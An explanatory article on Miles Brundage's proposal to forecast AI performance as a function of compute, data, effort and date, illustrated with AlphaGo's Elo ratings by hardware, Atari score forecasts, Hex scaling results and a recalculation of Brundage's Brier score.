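# Modelling AI Progress: Forecasts of Performance at Given Levels of Effort, Data and Hardware

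## The proposal and its terms

Modelling AI progress means describing, explicitly and preferably in numbers, how well artificial intelligence systems perform particular tasks, which resources that performance depends on, and how it is likely to change. Analysts were already doing this for other technologies, such as clean energy, when Miles Brundage, a researcher at Arizona State University, called for the same in AI. He was responding to the reaction in early 2016 when the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, a victory many people called sudden. Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that hardly anybody was modelling such trends rigorously. He wanted regular forecasts of "possible ranges of future progress in different domains given different effort/data/hardware levels". Without them, he wrote, breakthroughs "may seem more surprising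 than they really should be".

### The parts of the proposal

The proposal is to forecast attainable performance, the best score a system could reach on a task with given resources at a given date. This can differ a lot from the best published score. If only small teams with ordinary machines have worked on a task, the record may be far below what a large, well-equipped team could achieve. The gap then closes all at once when such a team tries, which can surprise even people who have followed the record for years.

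A domain, such as Go, video games or speech recognition, is a family of tasks scored in a common way. Brundage asks for a separate forecast for each domain because resources differ between them. For example, transcribed speech may be plentiful while records of another skill are scarce.

Most of the systems in question learn through training, in which a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers to examples or its results in practice games improve. Data are the examples it learns from. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a system uses, either in training (training compute) or later, when it answers a question or picks a move (inference compute). Brundage uses "hardware" to mean the computing resources available for building and running a system. A team's hardware and time determine how much compute it can use. Effort is the human work of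 improving a system, including applying expert knowledge of the task and patiently tuning the system for it.

In one line, for each domain:

P = f(compute, data, effort, date)

where P is attainable performance. Brundage gave no equation, and this one is only shorthand for his sentence. The date is in it because the field learns. Two teams with identical machines, examples and staff, one working in 2006 and the other in 2016, would not get the same result, since the later team could use ten more years of published methods. Hold the other three inputs fixed, and whatever P gains from one year to the next is the gain from better methods.

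The word "range" in Brundage's sentence could mean two things. One is the spread of performance attainable on a single date with different resources, from a lone hobbyist's to the richest laboratory's. The other is the uncertainty at each level of resources, because nobody knows exactly what a given budget will buy two years from now. A complete forecast would need both. It would also be conditional on somebody committing the stated resources. Whether anyone will is a separate question, more about money and motives than about algorithms.

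Regularity matters because forecasts become outdated as methods, prices and budgets change, and because forecasters who never return to old forecasts never learn how good they were. Brundage later said he kept his own forecasts short-term so that he could find out within a year or so whether he had been right.

### Keeping score

Forecasting performance requires a scale to measure it on. The scale often comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems built by different people at different times. For image recognition, the score might be the share of pictures a system labels correctly.

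Games between two players have no such answer key, and there researchers mostly use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's rating goes up after wins and down after losses, by more when the result was unexpected. The gap D between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

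A player with a 200-point lead should collect about 76% of the points over a long match, because 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316 and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76. A lead of 100 gives 64%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding the same number to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A rating of 2,500 in one pool of players is not comparable with 2,500 in another unless members of the two pools have played each other.

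### What the existing work lacked

Brundage had made the fuller case a few months before the AlphaGo post, in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015). Brundage complained that people who argued about runaway machine intelligence or mass unemployment each relied on some model of AI progress, but rarely explained it in enough detail for others to test its assumptions or extrapolate from it. Brundage published it through a workshop on AI, ethics and society that met in Phoenix in February 2016.

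Much of the forecasting at the time tried to predict the year in which "human-level AI" would arrive. There had been at least nine surveys about future progress, and the researchers who answered them disagreed widely. Brundage objects to the question itself. AI systems already far exceeded people at some tasks while trailing them at others, so a single date for general human-level AI describes progress poorly. That date is also unhelpful for many purposes. A system well short of human level overall may still take over a task that somebody does for a living, and even a correct date for full equality would not warn that person. Brundage adds that a model can be useful without dates. A plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate would already help the public and policymakers, and writing a model down exposes its assumptions to criticism.

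Two bodies of work came closer to what he wanted. One was the literature on evaluating AI, in which researchers design benchmarks and compare systems on them. Brundage complains that these studies are static, because they record where a system stands but not how the field got there or how fast it is moving. Their designers also tend to want progress on one particular benchmark, so they have little reason to ask how different benchmarks relate to one another. He does adopt José Hernández-Orallo's distinction between testing a specific task and testing a broader ability, and uses it to suggest a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, abilities such as language or vision in the middle, and single tasks at the bottom.

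The other was technology roadmapping. Armed forces often commission roadmaps, with milestones set 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. But the milestones are usually qualitative and often seem to rest on intuition, with little explanation of method, and different roadmaps divide a field differently. Brundage knew of several for robotics but no detailed one for AI. Benchmark studies don't make forecasts, roadmaps make them from few measurements, and neither connects performance to the resources that produced it.

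### States of the art

Researchers usually call the best result so far "the state of the art". Brundage proposes that they speak of several states of the art, each for a given level of hardware, data and human tuning. For example, a machine vision algorithm has one best performance on an ordinary consumer's computer and another on the world's largest cluster, and which matters depends on the question. The consumer computer result is more relevant to someone wondering what will soon run on household devices. Brundage therefore wants researchers to state the conditions behind a score, in numbers if they can.

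Brundage's own later forecasts show why it matters to forecast performance separately for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Researchers at the time tested learning programs on several dozen Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a professional game tester. At the start of 2017, Brundage extended the trend in the best median score across the games and predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports the results, which look quite different when the effort, data and hardware involved are listed with them.

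| Year and conditions | Best median Atari score |
|---|---|
| 2016, the same settings for every game | about 150% |
| 2016, settings tuned game by game | about 250% |
| 2017, resources comparable to those of the 2016 work (a system named Rainbow) | 223% |
| 2017, far more compute and game experience (a system named Ape-X) | 434% |

Brundage's forecast came true comfortably if judged by the top result alone, but it failed when results were compared at similar resources. With uniform settings, the record rose by about 284 percentage points in a year, while the score at roughly constant resources rose by about 73, a quarter as much. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, thought that comparing the top result with earlier ones partly measured how much computing power researchers could get. He also saw a case for counting the top result, since making a method work across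 many machines is an achievement too. Brundage marked the forecast as true because he had set no limit on compute, but he warned that without one readers might imagine more progress than there had been.

### How hardware and software interact

Brundage describes four connections between compute and methods. These make the function f harder to handle, because gains in performance can't simply be divided into points from faster machines and points from better ideas.

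- Faster hardware raises the performance attainable with a given algorithm. In deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units, it lets researchers use larger networks and more data within a reasonable time.
- Better software lets a system use more hardware, by dividing the work among many machines that run in parallel.
- Either one can make a system faster at the same level of skill. A more efficient algorithm does so on the same machine, and a faster machine does so with the same algorithm.
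- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and so find better algorithms sooner.

The connections are qualitative, and Brundage says their strength has to be measured. The one figure he cites comes from a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who found that in several domains better algorithms had contributed about 50 to 100% as much to improvement as better hardware. That implies hardware contributed about half to two-thirds of the improvement from the two combined.

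But the list gives reasons to treat such shares with care. If a new method does nothing for a small machine and a great deal for a large cluster, the gain comes from the method and the cluster jointly, and any split between them is partly a convention. Ape-X is an example, since its designers had found a different way to divide the learning among machines. Some of what looks like pure algorithmic progress also happened because researchers had faster computers to try ideas on, so compute used across the whole field affects P through the date as well as directly. Speed matters too, because a score means little unless the tester fixes how long the system may take. Brundage concludes from this only that a model should treat hardware progress as an explicit variable, and that scenarios should allow for its uncertainty.

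### Two roles for human work

Human effort is the most awkward of the inputs, because it enters Brundage's account twice and points in opposite directions.

A given score demonstrates more progress when people did less work to fit the system to its task. Brundage's example is DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or helping it identify what was on the screen. The skill this work requires matters as well as the hours. If applying a method to a new domain once took a graduate student and an amateur can now get the same result, that is progress even though the score has not changed. Brundage writes that human input is "inversely proportional" to the progress shown. Since neither has an agreed unit, this is better read as a general claim that less input shows more progress than as a formula. The comparison works only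 when everything else is equal. Human effort also doesn't indicate a weak system when people work alongside it to improve their joint performance.

People also cause progress by inventing the methods. More research effort should mean faster improvement, so a forecaster needs to estimate the scale and quality of that effort. Brundage mentions research years adjusted for quality as a possible measure, and notes that studies of clean energy have used funding as a proxy.

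So the same expert's month of work can make a result less impressive and the next result more likely, and a model has to keep these two effects separate. In the shorthand above, "effort" is best taken as the work that one project puts into its own system. Everyone else's work reaches that project through published methods, so the model accounts for it through the date. The division is rough, because a team that tunes a system for one game may find an idea that is useful everywhere.

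### Combining abilities, and the effects on work

A model for each domain still leaves out whether separate abilities can be combined in one system, which matters for jobs. One program may handle language impressively and another may be good at interpreting what a camera sees, but that doesn't mean anyone can build a single system to do the job of a customer service worker who needs both abilities. At the time, people commonly claimed that the sub-fields of AI were advancing quickly and integrated systems much more slowly.

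Brundage's suggestion comes from psychology, where some researchers explain the correlation between people's mental abilities by supposing that each ability helps the others to develop. A model of AI could likewise include interactions between abilities, positive where combining them helps and negative where putting them in one system reduces performance. A forecaster could then extrapolate both the separate abilities and how easily they combine. Brundage had no data for the interaction terms, and this is the least developed part of the paper. Ten abilities would already give 45 pairs to estimate, not counting larger combinations.

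Brundage mainly wanted to use such forecasts to anticipate how AI would affect employment. Economists and others had competing theories about which tasks resist automation. Some pointed to non-routine work, others to social skill, creativity or the handling of objects. He criticised these theories, as he had benchmarks, for assuming a particular state of the art and not allowing for change over the coming decades. Workers therefore couldn't use them to estimate how long machines would lack the skills that kept their jobs safe.

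For economic questions, P has to be a set of measurements, some of them about money, that differ somewhat from those researchers favour. An average score can hide rare but disastrous failures, and a company that fears lawsuits may reject a system that beats people nearly every time. Adapting a system to each new workplace may cost more than the system saves. Robots need sensors and moving parts, whose prices follow their own trends. Many jobs also combine services, such as delivering food and chatting with the customer. Brundage therefore wants modellers to study demand too, meaning what kind of machine service people will accept and at what price.

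### The forecasting findings behind it

Brundage drew on studies of past forecasts to argue that such models could be predictive. He took from them that short-term technology forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, that quantitative forecasts do better than qualitative ones, and that, in AI specifically, predictions from a model do better than predictions from intuition. He wrote in the AlphaGo post that even a naive model is often better than no model. He also cited work by Béla Nagy and colleagues, who found that many technologies improve at broadly similar rates and that a simple exponential curve, one with constant percentage growth, often fits them surprisingly well.

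The first two comparisons come from a 2012 study by Carie Mullins for the US Department of Defense. Her team judged 2,092 old forecasts specific enough to assess and was able to check 1,055 of them against events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). That is a large sample for this subject, but it leaves out about half of the assessable forecasts.

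A later study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), complicates both findings. She tested 423 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, on economics, population and energy as well as technology. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 passed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Among these forecasts, no time frame did better than another. Short technology forecasts may still be more accurate than long ones, but accuracy does not seem to keep declining steadily once the horizon is past ten years. The margin for error also widens with the horizon, which favours the longest forecasts. Trend analysis beat expert opinion, as Brundage would expect. Qualitative trend analysis did too, which suggests that following a trend may matter as much as having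 numbers.

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This is a reason for a proposal like Brundage's to use both, with experts naming the developments worth tracking and fitted trends providing the dates. Muehlhauser (2019) is more sceptical about the evidence as a whole. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he found it difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasting exercises, partly because forecasters had often stated their predictions too loosely for anyone to judge them.

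The comparison between models and intuition in AI has less evidence behind it. Brundage took it from a 2014 study of famous AI predictions, which are not a representative sample. His own record is a small further test. He graded twelve forecasts for 2017 by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). He scored 0.22, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. As he had predicted, the forecasts he extrapolated from data did well. His errors were all overestimates, and they came from trusting a few optimistic experts or a sense that some research area was hot. But his clearest successes were three overlapping forecasts about Atari scores, and by Bellemare's estimate none would have held at equal compute.

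## AlphaGo adjusted for hardware, data and effort

In October 2015, AlphaGo played ten games of Go against Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround the most territory. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five informal ones, which had shorter time limits. In March 2016, a newer version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

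No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap (extra stones for the weaker player at the start). Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who built AlphaGo at DeepMind, wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had believed this to be at least a decade away. In 1997, the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or more, according to *Notch one more for computers*. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage agreed that it was impressive but wanted to know how much of the jump would remain after adjusting for the hardware, data and effort behind it.

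### How the program chooses a move

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. From 2006 the leading programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the current position, records how often each move leads to a win, and devotes more of the later simulations to the moves that are doing well. In the older programs, each simulation ended with a rollout, in which the program played fast, crude moves until the game was over.

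AlphaGo's designers added two neural networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, based on what strong players choose, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, and AlphaGo averages this estimate with the result of a rollout. More machines or more time allow more simulations per move, so the program's strength depends on inference compute as well as training.

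### Hardware

Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo on different machines, giving each one 2 seconds per move. The CPUs (general-purpose processors) carried out the search and the rollouts, while the GPUs (graphics chips) ran the neural networks. Search threads are simulations that run in parallel.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
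| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The top version is rated 987 points above the bottom one, so the bottom version should win only about one game in 300 between them. Hardware alone took the program from far below Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 to well above it, which Brundage describes as going from amateur to professional strength.

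Adding a second GPU to a machine with one gained 557 points, more than half of the total. Going from 2 GPUs to 280 added only 430 points. A single GPU had to run both networks, which may explain why the second one helped so much.

Brundage's main point is that AlphaGo running on one GPU was only slightly stronger than rival programs. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone rated 1,929 with 32 CPUs and Zen rated 1,888 with 8 CPUs. These were the two strongest commercial programs, and neither used GPUs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs and rated 3,140, which was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. With one GPU, AlphaGo's lead falls to 252 points, so about four-fifths of the lead depends on its larger machines. Brundage's description is a little ungenerous, because a lead of 252 points means an expected score of 81%, and Crazy Stone had 5 seconds per move while AlphaGo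 had 2.

Hardware alone does not account for the other four-fifths. Silver and colleagues ran every rival on the best configuration it supported, so Crazy Stone could not simply have been moved to 280 GPUs. Go programmers had also tried very large machines before. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes two wins over professionals in 2008. MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, while Crazy Stone, on an 8-core personal computer, beat a 4-dan professional with eight stones. (Dan ranks go up with skill, and professionals have their own scale.) *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, counts one professional rank as a third of a stone, a rough conversion that puts the two programs within half a stone of each other. These are single games, but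 they don't suggest that a huge machine was enough to reach professional level with the methods of 2008.

The same site gives an even clearer example of how the benefit of hardware depends on methods. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs because they had no search method that could exploit the extra speed. Tree search provided one, and AlphaGo's networks then let programmers make good use of hundreds of GPUs. Much of AlphaGo's lead therefore came from the combination of networks and hardware.

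### Data

DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the next move in human games from KGS, an online Go server. The training set had 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, while the best result from other groups was 44.4%. DeepMind trained a simpler predictor, which chose the moves in rollouts, on another 8 million positions from a different server.

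Brundage thought the KGS games might have helped make AlphaGo's performance possible, but he had not looked closely at the data rival programs learned from. Silver and colleagues did not rate a version trained without human games, so there is no figure for the data adjustment.

Human games were also not enough to train the value network. When the team trained it on complete KGS games, it memorised their outcomes. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual results, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network predicted results almost as well for new positions as for those in its training data.

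DeepMind had therefore used compute to generate part of its data. On 50 GPUs, training took about three weeks on the human games, a day to improve the policy network through self-play, and a week for the value network. Brundage's hardware comparison leaves out all of this training compute because it covers only the machines AlphaGo used to play.

### Effort

Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on the AlphaGo team, and the Nature paper has 20 authors. Only one or two people at Facebook were working on darkforest, a rival program that also used neural networks. The Escapist describes Crazy Stone as the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom, over seven years.

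Team members David Silver and Aja Huang had substantial experience with Go and Go programs, and Brundage argues that this guided the choice of networks and the order of the training stages. The search also used some hand-made Go features. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by simply applying DQN, its existing Atari program, to Go.

AlphaGo took more people to build than the best existing programs, but Silver and colleagues report that its rollouts used less hand-crafted knowledge. Human work helps a system but makes its score less impressive, so the larger team makes AlphaGo's result less impressive and the lighter use of hand-crafted knowledge makes it more so. Nobody knows what rating a team of two would have reached with the same machines. Brundage concluded that the size of the effort should slightly lower our estimate of the milestone's significance.

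### From 2 seconds to 5 minutes

Before the match with Lee, Brundage extended the relation between GPUs and ratings in DeepMind's tests to the rough equivalent of 5 minutes per move, which was closer to match conditions than the tests' 2 seconds. The projected rating was about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He concluded that AlphaGo might match Lee through more hardware or thinking time alone, and that algorithmic improvements since October gave it a very good chance of winning.

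The projection assumes that each doubling of resources adds the same number of points, however strong the program already is, and that extra time is equivalent to extra GPUs. Five minutes is 150 times as long as 2 seconds, or about 7.2 doublings. The projection starts from the largest version's rating of 3,168, and the result depends heavily on which part of DeepMind's table is used to estimate the points gained per doubling.

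| Part of the table used | Points per doubling of GPUs | Projected rating at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 280 GPUs | 121 | about 4,050 |
| 8 to 280 GPUs | 54 | about 3,560 |
| 176 to 280 GPUs | 42 | about 3,470 |

Brundage's figure of 3,500 agrees with the flatter upper part of the curve. The spread of almost 600 points comes entirely from the choice of slope. A player rated that far below an opponent would have almost no chance of winning.

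Even the lower slopes might be too steep for the strongest players. A forum analysis, *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, estimates that doubling Crazy Stone's time added 0.87 of a dan rank at 3 dan and 0.63 at 6 dan, and might add only 0.3 of a stone near the top of the professional scale. Part of this decline may come from the units, because the number of Elo points in a dan varies with level.

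The 4–1 result fits the projection but is only a weak test of it. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of five games about 19% of the time. A score of 80% implies a lead of about 240 points, but five games are far too few to measure a lead. The program had also changed. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the system in the Nature paper as version 13 and the one in Seoul as version 18, with a higher rating. The match therefore doesn't show how much extra time alone would have helped the older version.

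### What forecasters had predicted

Few people had made explicit forecasts, and the forecasts Brundage found disagreed. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. Coulom, a leading expert on the subject, told Wired magazine that he expected it to take another decade. Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

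Brundage counts Yamashita as one year off. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020), a history for the research group AI Impacts, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That would make Yamashita two years off. Bowling was right either way, although a forecast of at most five years is easier to get right than a forecast of a single year.

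The trend itself explains much of the disagreement between Yamashita and Coulom. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, Zen's rank on KGS rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. Computer-go.info treats the top professional rank as equivalent to an amateur 9 dan. At that rate, Zen would have gained the remaining four ranks by 2015. But Silver and colleagues give its highest KGS rank as 6 dan, only one more than in 2012. Extending that slower rate from late 2015 puts the top professional rank nine years away, close to Coulom's decade.

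The same method therefore gives a near-perfect forecast or a very poor one depending on when the forecaster stops collecting data, which weakens Yamashita's success as evidence for trend extrapolation. Brundage himself says that an update in 2015 would probably have led Yamashita to adjust his date. Another burst of progress followed. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly ranked around 7 dan, and Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months.

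These records also don't account for resources. Computer-go.info plots programs that ran on two-core laptops at a November 2014 event on the same graph as AlphaGo running on its cluster of more than a thousand CPUs. A forecaster can't tell from the graph whether progress has slowed because the methods have stalled or because nobody has bought a larger machine. Brundage wanted forecasters to allow for improvement beyond the small-team trend if someone made a large new investment. The closest anyone came to that in advance was at a gathering of game AI experts about a year earlier, where Alex Champandard reported general agreement that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. The experts were right, but they didn't predict how far or how fast the programs would improve.

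### The case for a break in the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew the opposite conclusion. In January 2016 he said the win over Fan came at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he saw it as a sign that much more powerful AI might be close. He set out a fuller argument during the Seoul match, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky 2016).

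He argues that powerful technologies often advance through big insights, which produce jumps that a smooth curve would not predict. Cheaper hardware makes the jumps larger, because a developer can apply each new insight on more machines at once. In his account, DeepMind overtook everyone else through such an insight. Its researchers reused tree search, which was widely known, but worked out most of the details from scratch and took little from the refinements that rivals had accumulated over years. Five months after beating Fan, the program beat one of the best players in the world.

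DeepMind's own tests support him on the importance of the networks. Silver and colleagues removed parts of the single-machine version and rated what remained.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Rollouts and value network | 2,077 |
| Rollouts and policy network | 2,416 |
| Rollouts and both networks | 2,890 |

The two networks, with the GPUs to run them, added 1,433 points, more than the 987 separating the smallest and largest machines. The value network accounts for 474 points if added last and 620 if added first, and the policy network for 813 or 959. This also qualifies the claim of a lone breakthrough, because the policy network made the larger difference and other groups had already trained networks to predict Go moves, though less accurately. The value network was more novel, since nobody had found a strong way to evaluate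 Go positions before.

Brundage overstates AlphaGo's strength when he writes that it outperformed all existing systems even without tree search. The version that chose moves directly from the policy network had a rating of 1,517, well below Crazy Stone and Zen. A version without rollouts did beat every rival program, but it still used tree search.

Yudkowsky's account has weak points too. The "decade" in the Nature paper described what people had believed rather than a trend fitted to data, and Yamashita's trend line had pointed to 2015. Yudkowsky also says that AI was roughly equal to the best human players for only "a week in late January", but he later added that AlphaGo's strange loss in the fourth game partly invalidated his post, and that machines might be superhuman in some ways but still beatable for longer than he had thought. Brundage also suspected that human skill spans a narrow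 range, because hardware could move one program across so much of it. Grace's history shows that this depends heavily on where the range begins. Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and took another 30 years to become superhuman. They crossed only the professional part quickly, in about a year and a half between the matches with Fan and Ke.

The two men agree more than they seem to about what happened. Both describe a company putting a great deal of research and computing power behind a promising method. They disagree about whether a forecaster should have foreseen the result. The adjustments show why the jump was large, but Brundage made them after DeepMind had published its measurements. Early in 2015, nobody outside the company could have known how a program with a value network would perform on hundreds of GPUs. A careful forecaster could have said that a well-funded attempt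 might succeed within a few years and that an unfunded field might need ten. That forecast would have made the result less surprising without predicting its date.

### Training without human games

Brundage wrote that success through self-play alone would be more impressive and should raise people's estimate of how general these methods are. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. After three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

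By Brundage's own standard, this reduces the adjustment for data. The KGS games may have made the first AlphaGo easier to build, but superhuman Go did not require them. AlphaGo Zero still learned from an enormous number of games, which it generated by playing itself. It could do this because a computer can apply the rules of Go and determine the winner without human help. A forecaster who assumed that the supply of expert games limited performance would have been wrong about Go, though a similar assumption could hold for a skill that a machine can't practise and score by itself.

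Later versions of AlphaGo also change how the hardware adjustment looks. AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against professionals around the start of 2017, ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips. DeepMind rated it at 4,858, about 1,700 points above the 280-GPU version of the first AlphaGo. Ratings from separate tests are only roughly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. It must come from better methods and more training, not from more hardware during play. Separating the effects of methods and training also requires accounting for the resources used in training.

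KataGo, an open-source program that can defeat top players, provides some later evidence on effort. David Wu released it in February 2019, having trained the first version on his employer's computers. DeepMind had needed a large team to find the method, but a few years after publication one developer with enough compute could build on it. In the shorthand P = f(compute, data, effort, date), reaching high performance took much less effort at the later date.

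### Measuring the curve in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is the best test of whether playing strength depends predictably on compute. It applied AlphaZero, DeepMind's general version of the self-play method, to Hex, a simpler game than Go. Two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex suited the study because its rules are simple and Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

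Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played 1,024 games between each pair of snapshots for the same board size. The strongest matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could set perfect play at a rating of zero and rate everything else below it. He then took the best rating any network reached with each amount of training compute. This is very close to Brundage's idea of several states of the art, but with measurements at every level of compute.

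Each board gave a curve with a flat stretch near random play, a steady rise, and another flat stretch at perfect play. On the rising part, Jones's fit is approximately

rating = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is training compute in arithmetic operations and n is the length of the board's side. Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. On a 9×9 board the formula reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and Jones's program could learn near-perfect play there in about three hours on one GPU.

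Jones also fitted the curve using only small boards and used it to predict performance on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell quickly as he included more boards. Progress was smooth, though he had wondered whether performance would spike when a network discovered some key idea. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern is not unique to Hex.

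He then varied the size of the search during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much inference compute at the same rating, until the search had shrunk to a single position. If that rate held for Go, which Jones did not test, giving AlphaGo 150 times as long per move would improve its play about as much as 70 times the training compute. Forecasters who track only one kind of compute could miss a large change in performance.

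The study supports Brundage's assumption of constant returns, within limits. Playing strength rises steadily in the middle of the curve, but it has to stop rising at perfect play, and nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from that point. AlphaGo's returns were also shrinking as DeepMind added machines, perhaps partly because it is hard to divide one search among so many processors.

Jones's smooth curves don't refute Yudkowsky, though, because every network in the study used the same learning algorithm. They show that researchers who already have a method can often predict from small experiments how it will perform with more compute. In 2015 DeepMind had AlphaGo's method, which forecasters outside the company lacked.

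## Reporting a score together with its cost

In April 2016, Brundage plotted the best scores that learning programs had achieved across several dozen Atari games. He extended the trend in the median score in two ways, assuming either that it would gain the same number of percentage points each year (linear) or that it would grow by a constant percentage (exponential). He expected new results to fall between the two projections, and in May he predicted a median of 190 to 250% by December. He admitted that the method wasn't very rigorous and that a serious version would include error bars.

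In January 2017 he thought the forecast had been about right, because two new DeepMind systems scored roughly at the bottom and top of his range. But according to the figures in his later review, the 2016 record reached that range only with settings tuned separately for each game. His one-sentence prediction didn't mention such tuning.

He forecast a median of 300 to 500% for 2017 by extending the same lines, a range that covered both linear growth and a moderate exponential. He also gave a 60% chance that the median would be in the upper half of that range. Ape-X's median of 434% was in the upper half, while Rainbow, the best system with resources like those of earlier work, was well below the range at 223%. For the mean, which a few very high scores can pull up, he gave a 60% chance of a figure between 1,500 and 4,000%, up from 877%.

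Brundage marked all three forecasts about scores as true, though Marc Bellemare believed that none would have held at equal compute. Some of the highest mean scores also came from more practice, using 300 million frames of play when 100 or 200 million was more typical.

### Two fields with the same record

Like the graph of Go programs, a chart of Atari records doesn't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. Suppose the best score rises by 50 points a year in each of two fields. In the first, every team uses a single GPU and all the progress comes from new methods. In the second, the methods never change, but the largest amount of computation used grows tenfold each year. The two charts would be identical, but if the amount of computation stopped growing, the first field would keep improving at the same rate and the second would stop improving.

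If performance is written as P = f(compute, data, effort, date), a chart of scores by date gives P and the date but not the other three inputs, so nobody can estimate f from it. A forecaster can still extend the trend line, but the extension is reliable only if resources keep growing at roughly their past rate, and nobody can tell what that rate was without a record of the resources used.

### Reworking the Brier score

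In his review, Brundage marks eleven forecasts for 2017 as true or false. The last column gives the squared difference between his stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | true | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | true | 0.16 |
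| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | true | 0.0025 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge, an especially hard Atari game | 70% | false | 0.49 |
| Over 120% on Labyrinth, another set of DeepMind test tasks | 60% | true | 0.16 |
| Impressive progress in transfer learning (reusing skills from one task on another) | 70% | false | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | false | 0.36 |
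| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | true | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in a top-three program at the annual StarCraft contest | 60% | false | 0.36 |
| The score of A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% of its data | 70% | true | 0.09 |

The gaps add up to about 2.32, and dividing by eleven gives 0.21. Brundage reported 0.22, a negligible difference, because the sum he printed includes a twelfth term of 0.36, for a 60% forecast that failed. That term apparently belongs to a sub-prediction he says he excluded, about which techniques would help transfer learning.

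Holding compute equal changes the score much more. The three forecasts about Atari scores become false, and their combined gap rises from 0.36 to 1.36. The Brier score increases to 0.30, or 0.31 with the extra term, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. So whether Brundage did better than chance in 2017 depends on whether compute is held equal, which he hadn't specified.

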